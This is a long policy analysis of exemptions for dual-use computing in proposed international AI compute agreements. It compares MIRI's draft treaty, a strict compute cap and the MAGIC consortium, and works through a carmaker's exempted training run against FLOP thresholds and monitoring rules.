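# Exemptions for dual-use computing in international AI agreements, and the conditions of monitoring attached to them

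## What an exemption in an AI compute agreement is

An AI compute agreement would be a treaty, or a looser pact between governments, that limits the computing power available for building and running artificial intelligence. "Compute" means both that power and the chips that supply it. An exemption, or carve-out, permits something the general rule would forbid or restrict, such as a hospital's training run above the limit or a defence ministry's data centre that inspectors may not enter. No binding international limit on AI compute appears to be in force in early December 2026. The debate about exemptions therefore concerns drafts and proposals, and most of the evidence comes from older agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology, where governments had to forbid a weapon while still allowing the industry around it.

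Proposals to limit AI work commonly set the limits in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Engineers estimate that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, a token being a word or part of one. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12), or about 10^24 FLOP. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP unless they have an exemption. Inference takes only about two operations per parameter per token, but a popular model handles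 so many requests that its inference can eventually use more FLOP than its training did.

### Why proposals limit chips and training runs

It would be hard to verify a ban on dangerous capabilities themselves, such as the ability to design a pathogen or disable a power grid. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not state UN policy, current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything reliable about it to another party. Behavioural tests can miss abilities that emerge after testing, according to *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Tests also require an existing model, so a limit on capability would usually catch violators only after they had built a model with the forbidden capability.

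The Board argues, roughly, that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms for five reasons. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of compute, and the amount has doubled about every six months over the past decade. Data centres are large physical objects, so other states can find them. Chips can't be copied as data and algorithms can, so a supplier can withhold them. Operations per second, memory and the links between machines can all be quantified. Finally, few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the supply.

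This supports the claim that compute can be counted much better than the claim that its purpose can be known. The Board itself notes that power meters and bandwidth monitors, which could be added to existing machines, reveal nothing about the content of a computation. An inspector using them might learn that ten thousand chips ran for two months in a pattern typical of training, but not what the model had been trained to do. Chips with built-in mechanisms might one day provide more information, but the expert estimates the Board collected of what this would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A scheme that tracks where hardware goes would also miss a developer who rents machines in another country.

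A compute limit restricts harmless work along with harmful work. The same cluster can train a model that detects tumours in scans, one that steers a car, a general-purpose assistant, or a model that finds and exploits flaws in other people's software. The general-purpose assistant is difficult to classify because the same model may help both a hospital's programmers and attackers trying to break into the hospital's computer systems.

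This report calls compute dual-use because it can be used both for purposes an agreement permits and for purposes it forbids, whoever is using it. The Centre for Future Generations instead takes its definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control arrangement among 42 countries, under which dual-use goods are those with both civilian and military uses. An AI agreement might draw a different line, for example by allowing an army to use a model that schedules truck repairs but forbidding a private company from trying to build a system beyond human control.

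### Four kinds of exemption

The simplest exemption covers activity below a set quantity, which is treated as too small to matter and requires no application. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of American universities that announced holdings of 100 to 300 H100s, the NVIDIA chip often used as a unit for counting AI hardware, and suggests that treating every chip as a security concern may be an overreaction. That seems right, but a user with few chips can still do a lot of computing over time. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If a training run gets 40 per cent of that in practice, 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips would need a month, and the universities' clusters would need roughly three to ten months, which is slow but possible. A cap on chips therefore exempts different users than a cap on FLOP,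 and an agreement meant to exempt small users has to specify which measure it uses.

Other exemptions depend on a run's purpose. An agreement might permit any training run for medicine, or any run to test the safety of AI systems. The size of the run then no longer determines whether it is exempt, and someone has to judge whether the stated purpose is the real one. This is difficult for safety testing because researchers who want to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack have to try to get it to do so, using much the same equipment and skills as an attacker.

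An exemption by actor or site covers everything the armed forces compute, or everything computed inside a listed facility, regardless of purpose. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach within its own jurisdiction by excluding systems for exclusively military use. A blanket exemption covers a whole class of actors or purposes without providing for approval or monitoring of individual cases.

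Lastly, an agreement can exempt nothing in advance and let developers apply for approval of each run. A committee might permit one laboratory's protein model and refuse another's larger one. An agreement can also combine these kinds of exemption. For example, a treaty could accept applications only for medical purposes and still require a decision on each.

### The parts of a conditional exemption

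An exemption conditioned on monitoring holds only while the activity is declared and open to agreed monitoring. For example, if an agreement forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, a group of hospitals would need an exemption to train a model on medical scans with three times that much compute.

An exemption has to specify which rule it departs from and by how much. Permission to use 3 × 10^24 FLOP on one run is narrow, while permission to "exceed the limit for medical research" could cover almost any run linked to a hospital. The hospitals then declare where the chips are, how many there are, what data they will use, how large the run will be, and who will receive the finished model. The Board describes a reporting scheme that would give such a declaration some credibility. Developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out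 the machines would confirm the notification before granting access, so the authorities could compare two accounts of the same run.

An exemption needs an approver, which could be a national ministry, a committee of the member states or a technical agency to which those states delegate the decision. The approver must have the power to reject a request and enough expertise to know when to do so.

In return, the hospitals accept monitoring. The Board lists human auditors, software logs that are hard to falsify, hardware that reports on its own activity, and legal protection for employees who expose false claims. Each of these places a burden on the applicant. Even disclosing a data centre's location or capacity can reveal strategically valuable information. The Board calls this conflict the "transparency-security tradeoff", and its suggestions for easing it include neutral data centres that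 rival states would build and guard together. Monitoring could also expose a hospital's patient records or an army's secrets, which are much harder to discuss.

The permission also needs a time limit, partly because training methods improve. In two years, 3 × 10^24 FLOP may produce a more capable model than it does today, so an old approval can come to permit more than the approver intended. The terms should also specify what ends the exemption early, such as a false declaration, a blocked inspection, or a test showing that the scan-reading model is good at something else. Ending the exemption has limited effect, because inspectors can have the chips switched off but the model already exists, and one with 70 billion parameters fits on a laptop's drive.

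Two agencies already run arrangements of this sort for other dual-use goods. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology. It also applies safeguards, which use accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has verified the destruction of the stockpiles that members declared and inspects industrial plants that handle chemicals with both civilian and military uses.

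### The diplomatic situation at the end of 2026

Nothing comparable exists for AI, and the two governments whose consent would matter most have only begun to talk. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held a first AI dialogue in September 2026. At the end of that month, both announced an ongoing dialogue. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives each side's official wording, which provides for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a channel for reporting incidents, and another exchange by or in November.

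Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Afterwards Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could report no details. Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* in the Czech outlet Volný. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, as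 TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November.

The talks have reportedly produced a principle about the use of military AI but no limit on the compute behind it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo thinks that even for the incident channel, both countries would first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably a technical staff. An approval body for exemptions would need all of that and the authority to refuse requests. In the same article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that September's modest results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

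The American position on institutions is another obstacle. Before the December summit of the G20, the group of large economies, a White House official said Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). An international approval body would clearly be one. But Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes members will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI that November. His principles include independent verification of AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Few people know what form the compact would take. The Greek outlet Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying a Politico report, expects private talks and no substantive step at the December summit.

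Within the United States, measures are either voluntary or only proposed. Six technology companies have promised the White House that they will introduce minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and have an outside auditor by the end of December, according to a White House statement reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has outlined legislation that would let a government block unsafe models and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful model to build its successor. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes both proposals, neither of which is law.

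The legally binding restrictions on AI chips are national. The most advanced NVIDIA chip that Chinese buyers can get from the United States is the H200, and only under licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These controls restrict a rival's access to hardware but do not limit what American companies may train at home.

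### Three positions and four disputed questions

A compute agreement can handle exemptions in three main ways. A technical body can grant them case by case, as in MIRI's draft. The agreement can allow none, on the view that every permitted run above the limit preserves the chips and expertise needed for a forbidden one. Or it can leave out military computing entirely, in the hope that governments will sign a treaty that does not apply to their armed forces.

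The choice depends on four questions. The first is whether monitors can recognise exempt use, since the same machines may produce both a medical model and a cyber weapon. The second is whether an approval body can decide well when the applicant knows more than it does and the applicant's government may have a seat on it. The third is whether inspectors can check military sites without learning secrets that no army would share. The fourth is whether exemptions grow over time, so that a narrow permission for hospitals becomes, after several renewals, the ordinary way around the limit.

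## Exemptions granted case by case by a technical body

MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed attempt to let a technical body decide who may exceed the limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty's articles and a commentary on each. It came out in November 2025 and was published again in a conference's proceedings the following July (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They set strict limits because they consider that danger extreme, so their exemptions give an idea of how much computing a strict agreement could still permit.

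### The limits

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. A developer needs approval and must accept monitoring for runs between 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, and 10^24 FLOP. Anyone may train a model below 10^22 FLOP without approval.

Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, has a lower cap, 10^23 FLOP. All training of models that predate the agreement counts as post-training. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the parameters of many of them. Inspectors could not stop people from using those models, but they might stop people from changing them much.

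Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce these rules. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a facility that its government has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Using 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes roughly twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones, and running at half their full speed, they would reach the Monitored Threshold in about a week and the Strict Threshold in two years. The definition of a cluster also covers separate machines with fast connections between them, so an owner can't avoid the rule by spreading a cluster over several rooms.

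Owners keep their chips and can continue to use them for permitted work, such as running existing models, but inspectors verify that use continuously. Inspectors would still monitor a training run that was exempt from the limits, because it would take place in a building they already watch.

The draft presumes that any developer who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's real purpose. The presumption would apply even to a hospital that, without an exemption, trained a large model to read scans. Other members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

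### Who decides

Article IV(4) lets the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the international agency the draft would create, authorise exemptions, or "carveouts", for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. A carveout may allow runs above the Strict Threshold under the CTB's oversight. It may also give runs between the two thresholds a presumption of approval, so the CTB would normally approve them unless it found a reason to refuse.

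The wording suggests that the CTB would first exempt a kind of activity, such as driving software, and then deal with each run under the draft's ordinary approval procedure.

The Director-General answers to an Executive Council, which at first has two members, the United States and China. The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the CTB. An exemption doesn't need a Council vote, but either country can block it.

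Each run above the Monitored Threshold then needs the written consent of two inspectors, one representing the United States and one representing China, who must be present at the facility. Either can withhold consent or demand changes. Article IV makes no exception for carve-outs. On a plain reading, then, a presumption of approval binds the CTB but not the inspectors, and a run above the Strict Threshold also needs their written consent.

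The inspectors also check that the training code uses only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the CTB maintains. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the list would probably include methods that existed before the agreement, so a later method in the code would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

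The Director-General can act alone only when waiting would create a security risk. They can then immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the limit on cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The provision does not mention carve-outs, and its emphasis on security suggests that it is meant for tightening the rules. The Director-General could therefore ban a kind of training immediately in an emergency, but a new exemption would still be subject to the vetoes.

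### Research and chip sales

The draft's rules are looser for research than for training. Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, such as work on better ways to train general-purpose models or on more efficient AI chips. It permits and encourages research on specific applications, including medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, provided the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Researchers need no permit for these applications. A division of the CTB interprets the boundary between restricted and permitted research and answers questions about it.

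This freedom could conflict with the whitelist. A team might legally invent a better way to train a tumour detector and then be unable to use it in any run above 10^22 FLOP until the CTB added the technique to the list.

Under the draft, members who want to move AI chips must give the CTB 14 days' notice and get its approval. There is a presumption of approval for sales within and between member states, and a presumption of denial for sales to non-members. Equipment for making AI chips has no presumption of approval even among members, and each transfer needs the Council's consensus. The stated reason is that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a chip factory could supply a country for many years after it left the agreement. The Council may also cap total production of AI chips at a level that replaces old ones and allows modest growth for approved uses. If the CTB granted many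 carve-outs, that cap would presumably have to rise.

### A worked example: a driving model

Suppose a carmaker wants to train a model that steers cars and needs 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the Strict Threshold. It has 2,000 H100s, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and gets half that in practice. The cluster performs 2,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5, or about 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, so the run takes about 5.1 million seconds, a little over eight weeks. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so the carmaker might pay about five million.

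The same amount of compute could produce a very different model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a general-purpose language model that MIRI describes as near the frontier, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The CTB can't tell from the size of the run whether the carmaker is building a driving system or a chatbot, so it has to look at the code and the data.

The 2,000 chips are already in a declared facility because they far exceed the limit of 16. The carmaker's government reports the planned run to the CTB and provides the training code, the estimated FLOP and supervised access to all the training data, which here would include a great deal of street video showing faces and number plates. CTB staff can review the data on site, with a log of who looked at what, and inspectors may not take storage devices away. If the carmaker refuses to show enough of the data, the CTB can deny the run on that ground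 alone. The CTB also approves in advance a set of small changes the engineers might make during training.

If no carve-out for driving software exists yet, the Director-General must deem the activity safe and the CTB must authorise a carve-out. Staff might ask why a driving model needs several billion words of text, or tell the carmaker to remove a collection of computer programs from its data. Once the CTB has agreed and neither Council member has objected, the two inspectors check the techniques against the whitelist and sign, and training can start.

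The cluster passes the Monitored Threshold in less than three hours and the Strict Threshold on the twelfth day. After that, the run is legal only because of the exemption. The CTB can ask for checkpoints (copies of the unfinished model), and its staff can test them.

Suppose a checkpoint from day 30 is good at finding flaws in software. The CTB can order a pause if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", a phrase the draft does not define. It can also pause a whole class of runs, which here might mean every driving model in training anywhere. But by day 30 the training run has already used about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the Strict Threshold. Article IV has no rule on what happens to a paused model, so the carmaker might keep its copy.

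The pause order might also fail. Each Council member can veto the CTB's decisions, and the draft does not exclude pause orders from that power. If the carmaker were American, the United States could apparently veto the pause. The draft gives the Chinese inspector no explicit right to withdraw consent once training has begun, and a Chinese complaint would go to a Council on which the United States has a veto. China's remaining options would be sanctions, stronger measures or withdrawal. This seems to me the most serious fault in the procedure. Letting either power's inspector stop a run as well as prevent one could fix it.

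If the run finishes normally, the carmaker will want to update the model as it collects more video. The post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP is 2 per cent of the compute used in the original run, and this cluster would reach it in 28 hours. Article IV(4) mentions the Strict and Monitored Thresholds but not the post-training ceiling, so it is unclear whether a carve-out could cover a large update.

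### The case for this kind of discretion

The best argument for exemptions is that FLOP is a crude measure of danger. Scher and colleagues themselves treat it as a stand-in for capability, which they would rather limit directly. A limit low enough to stop a dangerous general-purpose model will also stop a specialised model of the same size that could do little harm. An exemption can allow a carmaker to train such a specialised model without raising the limit for everyone else.

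Banning all such work would sacrifice substantial benefits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes this point about a more drastic measure, switching off AI chips altogether. It argues that AI systems could be creating large economic value or supporting critical services, so verification should let permitted activities continue. The same reasoning applies to a new medical model, although the loss from never training it is harder to measure than the loss from switching off a service people already use.

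Exemptions may also make governments more willing to join an agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and argues that allowing permitted work to continue increases the political will for one. Under MIRI's draft, members can buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while outsiders mostly can't buy them, which gives governments a reason to join.

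Koopmanschap and Barten also think inspectors could reliably control a facility like the carmaker's, because as a last resort someone can cut the power to every chip in it. An exemption there is therefore less risky than one at an unmonitored site. But their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty disputes, so it can't settle whether the United States would let a Chinese official stand in an American data centre and refuse to sign.

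MIRI delegates the details to a technical body because nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train superintelligence, and it describes its own starting limits as a gamble. If the limits are wrong, a technical body can change them much faster than governments could renegotiate a treaty. Article XIII lets the CTB test models from declared runs and use the results to decide whether to revise the limits. Exempted runs could be especially informative, since inspectors would see what models above the Strict Threshold can do.

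### Missing rules and two vetoes

Article IV(4) is a single paragraph with no criteria for deciding that an activity is safe, no deadline for the decision, no appeal against a refusal and no expiry date for a carve-out. The carmaker could wait a year for an answer. If it were granted a carve-out, that might last as long as the agreement, even as better methods made each permitted run more powerful.

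Some of these gaps are reasonable in a draft. The draft leaves many details to annexes and cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under that treaty, each country settled the specific rules for inspections separately with the IAEA. An annex could easily set a 60-day deadline and a two-year expiry date.

Criteria would be harder to write. The obvious candidate is the Article VIII test of whether the work advances general cognitive capabilities. A model that recognises tumours in scans would probably qualify for an exemption, but a driving model that also understands spoken instructions and can explain its decisions might not. Many safety evaluations might not qualify either, because researchers sometimes need a capable general-purpose model to test. If the Director-General applied the test strictly, the exemption for safety research could exclude much of the research it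 is supposed to protect.

An annex can't fix the vetoes because they are part of the agreement's basic structure. The draft lets either power block an exempted run without giving reasons, by vetoing the carve-out or by having its inspector withhold consent. An American inspector could refuse a Chinese driving model because it was dangerous or because American companies were selling a rival product, and the Chinese government would have trouble proving which.

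Fear of retaliation might restrain both governments, since each would have its own applications pending. It might also lead them to trade favours, with each accepting a run it had doubts about. Other countries would have little to trade. If a Korean carmaker's application stalled, the Korean government could use the draft's dispute procedure. But unresolved disputes go to the Council, where the governments that blocked the run would hear the complaint. Adding members to the Council would make it more representative, but would also give each new member a veto.

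The Korean carmaker would also have to trust the United States and China with its secrets. The CTB must protect applicants' data from copying and unauthorised disclosure, but it must also give both countries all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. The paper does not explain how the CTB could fully meet both duties if an application contained valuable code. A separate article provides gentler inspections for sensitive government facilities, but commercial secrecy alone would not clearly qualify a company for them.

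The paper defends giving the two powers this much control because no agreement can work unless both join, and because a consensus rule protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. I find the first point persuasive. The United States would hardly accept a system in which an international official could let China exceed the limits over American objections, and China would hardly accept the reverse. But a system that either rival can block will probably grant few exemptions when relations are bad. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would accept that mistake, but it would make the exemption of little use to a hospital waiting for permission.

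### Whether the thresholds are too low

The lower the thresholds, the more exemptions developers will need. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its limits observed that the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model at 10^26. The commenter warned that a limit so far below both might meet resistance, but also thought that regulators' recent retreat from their own rules could lead people to want a stricter halt. MIRI's *Summary* estimates that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

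The difference is larger than this comparison suggests. The European and Californian figures mark where developers take on extra duties, while MIRI's Strict Threshold marks where a ban begins. The nearest equivalent in MIRI's draft is the Monitored Threshold, where supervision starts, which is a thousand times lower than the European figure.

MIRI agrees that its limits are well below current frontier models, which it does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. It argues that the world should stop well short of the danger because nobody knows where it begins. It also assumes that an agreement would take a year or two to take effect, by which time developers would get more capability from the same compute. In reply to a commenter, one of the draft's authors said the post had concentrated on what would be safe, and did not dispute that existing thresholds reflect what was politically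 feasible.

This is a reasonable argument for starting low, but a low limit makes the carve-outs more important. If the Strict Threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the carmaker would need no carve-out, but any company could train a general-purpose model with ten times the compute the draft allows. A low limit with carve-outs permits the driving model and still forbids the chatbot, provided inspectors can tell them apart, which depends on how well they can check what chips are doing.

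Another commenter raised the opposite worry, that superintelligence might need as little as 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. No agreement could enforce a limit that low. MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably find even clusters of 16 H100s. But at MIRI's assumed speed, the carmaker would need ten years to train its driving model on 16 hidden chips, so a company like this has a strong reason to apply for an exemption rather than cheat.

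### The earlier draft and more permissive proposals

A different version of the scheme appears in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft has nearly the same limits and the same list of possible exemptions, but gives the decisions to a larger body, the International Superintelligence Agency.

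| | *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Carve-outs | Need a two-thirds vote of the Council | Stand unless a Council member vetoes them |
| Runs between the two thresholds | Silence from the agency for 30 days counts as approval | US and Chinese inspectors must both consent in writing |
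| Delays | The agency can extend its review, but governments can appeal | No deadline or appeal |
| Information about declared runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | The CTB shares it with the United States and China |

In a 15-member body, a carve-out would need ten votes. Neither the United States nor China could block one alone, and a Korean or Brazilian applicant could look for support among the elected members. But ten governments would have to actively support the carve-out, whereas under the later draft it needs only two governments to stay silent. The 30-day rule covers only runs below the Strict Threshold, so it would not help the carmaker. The agency could also extend its review any number of times.

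The earlier draft is fairer to applicants, but it requires the great powers to place much more trust in an international agency. Its notes acknowledge that governments might refuse, and suggest a narrower arrangement between the United States and China instead. The November draft is close to that alternative. Given US opposition to new international AI bodies, even the smaller CTB would be hard to negotiate.

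Proposals other than MIRI's also require prior approval. Four of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would have an authority approve training runs before they start. Two of those four, one by Anthony Aguirre and the other by Miotti and colleagues, would also license developers or users. A licence lets an authority judge a company once and then rely partly on its record, which could save time for a carmaker that retrains its model every few months. However, the authority would need to notice if the company changed.

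Other proposals avoid the need for exemptions by not banning large runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) sets out a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would require rigorous oversight of development above a compute threshold, with audits of the models, of information security and of how the company is run. According to the post *new ai safety treaty paper out*, national AI safety institutes would work together as a network and could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. A developer that passed the audits could therefore continue while it was still uncertain whether its model was dangerous. MIRI's Article IV(4) would stop work in that case, because a developer above the Strict Threshold may not begin unless the Director-General considers the activity safe.

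*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends an even lighter rule at the national level. Governments would examine systems above 10^26 FLOP more closely and raise that threshold over time so that it affected only a few companies. The carmaker's run is a twentieth of that size, so neither it nor a general-purpose language model trained with the same compute would attract the extra scrutiny.

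## Refusing all exemptions, or leaving military computing out entirely

MIRI's draft requires a technical body to judge whether a run above the limit is safe. Two other approaches avoid that judgement. Under a strict cap, nobody may exceed the limit for any purpose. A blanket military exemption leaves the armed forces out of the agreement, so no international body has to rule on a military run.

### A treaty with no exemptions

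*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a strict ban that covers "civilian or military" work. Andrea Miotti, of the AI company Conjecture, prepared the draft with Akash Wasil. Every member would have to prohibit developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP. Another clause prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence however little compute they need.

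A lower limit, the Danger Threshold, is 10^21 FLOP. Developers between the two thresholds must show that they follow their government's safeguards, which might include outside audits and security rules. One H100 chip working at 40 per cent of its full speed would reach 10^21 FLOP in 29 days, so these rules would affect many small companies and university groups. The treaty removes national regulators' discretion only above the cap, so they would still have many decisions to make below it.

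No one could exempt an individual developer from the cap. Members could only change the cap itself, at a conference held in Geneva at least once a year, and Miotti expects them to lower it as better methods get more from the same compute. Members would also negotiate to create an agency that would study very powerful systems and adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI safely.

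The draft treaty covers verification in much less detail. Members would report where their large concentrations of advanced chips are, and would negotiate "in good faith" over letting independent evaluators investigate on their territory. Because the cap also applies to armies, those evaluators might need to enter military data centres. The draft leaves the terms of access to later talks, so it forbids military exemptions without settling how violations would be detected.

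Even a single limit needs careful definitions. The treaty counts FLOP in 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading most of a modern training run might not count. A conversion rule would fix that. The ban on possession is a bigger problem, because people have already downloaded many models above the cap. MIRI's draft lets them keep using those models, while Miotti's treaty would require governments to outlaw them.

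*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposed that most of the major AI powers sign the treaty within a year of the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. That deadline has passed, and no government has adopted the treaty.

### One project above the cap

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggest the same cap but would let one institution exceed it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The exempt institution, MAGIC, would be the world's only advanced AI facility, and its member states would support it jointly. Member states would require cloud companies to block large runs by anyone else, and would restrict sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

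MAGIC would start with models about as capable as the largest of 2023, such as GPT-4, and try to build versions whose safety it could prove. It would slowly move on to more capable models if it succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for new research. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first products to be scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and they want all members to share the benefits.

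For security, the facility would have no internet connection, and its scientists would face background checks and a ban on similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues mention Singapore as a possible site, partly because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

In *Taking control*, Miotti also proposes that MAGIC set the cap and certify the national regulators who supervise smaller runs. MAGIC would maintain an emergency system that could halt training or withdraw a model from use, with regular drills. In one example drill, a government would get OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

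MAGIC is close to a blanket exemption for a single actor, since nobody outside it would have to approve its individual runs. It differs from a military exemption because its members would control it jointly and all know where it was.

### Reasons for refusing exemptions

A strict cap makes a violation easier to recognise, because the size of a training run is enough to show that it is illegal. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors who learned of a run as large as the carmaker's would have to compare its code and data with the permission, since the run might be an approved driving model.

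Hausenloy and colleagues think governments could begin enforcing a cap without new monitoring at home, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs. These records would help with rented machines. But armies and large AI companies can own their data centres, and someone independent would have to check their reports. Inspectors would still need to tell one large training run from many small ones, or from inference with a permitted model.

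Another advantage is that developers gain nothing by lying about their purpose. Someone who wants to build a chatbot has no reason to call it driving software if both are illegal at that size. Even a truthful application for an exemption may describe a model badly because, as Hausenloy and colleagues point out, some capabilities have become evident only after millions of people started using a model.

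Companies would also have no individual permission to lobby for. They could still press governments to raise the cap, but a higher cap would help their competitors as much as themselves. This should weaken their incentive to lobby, although a few very large companies might well lobby together.

The most serious objection to case-by-case approval is that the Director-General in MIRI's draft may have no reliable way to judge whether a general-purpose model is safe. In *Taking control*, Miotti wants developers of risky models to prove that their models are safe, as operators of nuclear plants must do for their plants, but he concedes that AI experts do not know how to do this. His own rules for runs between the thresholds depend on the same kind of proof, so the objection counts against them too. It is weaker for a model trained only on medical scans, which has far fewer ways to cause harm.

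### Lost uses and concentrated power

Miotti believes the danger comes mainly from scaling, the effort to build ever larger and more autonomous systems. He thinks most useful AI, such as cancer detection and trading algorithms, does not need scaling. Hausenloy and colleagues similarly say that systems for medical imaging and fraud detection would be unaffected.

That holds only for systems below the cap. The hospitals could not train their scan-reading model, nor the carmaker its driving model. Smaller models might work nearly as well, or they might miss tumours or misjudge junctions. Without training the larger ones, nobody can know how much would be lost.

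A fixed cap also affects more people as computing gets cheaper. Hausenloy and colleagues cite compute policy researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough compute for a state-of-the-art model in 2023. At the cost MIRI later estimated, a medium-sized company could afford a run of 10^24 FLOP. If members also lowered the cap as methods improved, specialised models that had not benefited from those methods could become illegal without becoming more dangerous.

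MAGIC might train the hospitals' model for them. Hausenloy and colleagues also mention a "compute bank" that MAGIC could use to provide computing power remotely. But MAGIC would have to decide which hospitals and diseases to put first. Applicants would lobby it much as they would lobby an approval body, and they would have no other provider if it turned them down.

This is part of a larger problem with concentrated power. In Miotti's version, MAGIC sets the cap above which it has a monopoly, so each time it lowered the cap it would gain exclusive control over more AI work. It would also help judge whether its own systems were safe enough to expand. Having a separate body set the cap would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would not stop the host country, or whichever country supplied most of the staff, from trying to seize the most powerful models in the world.

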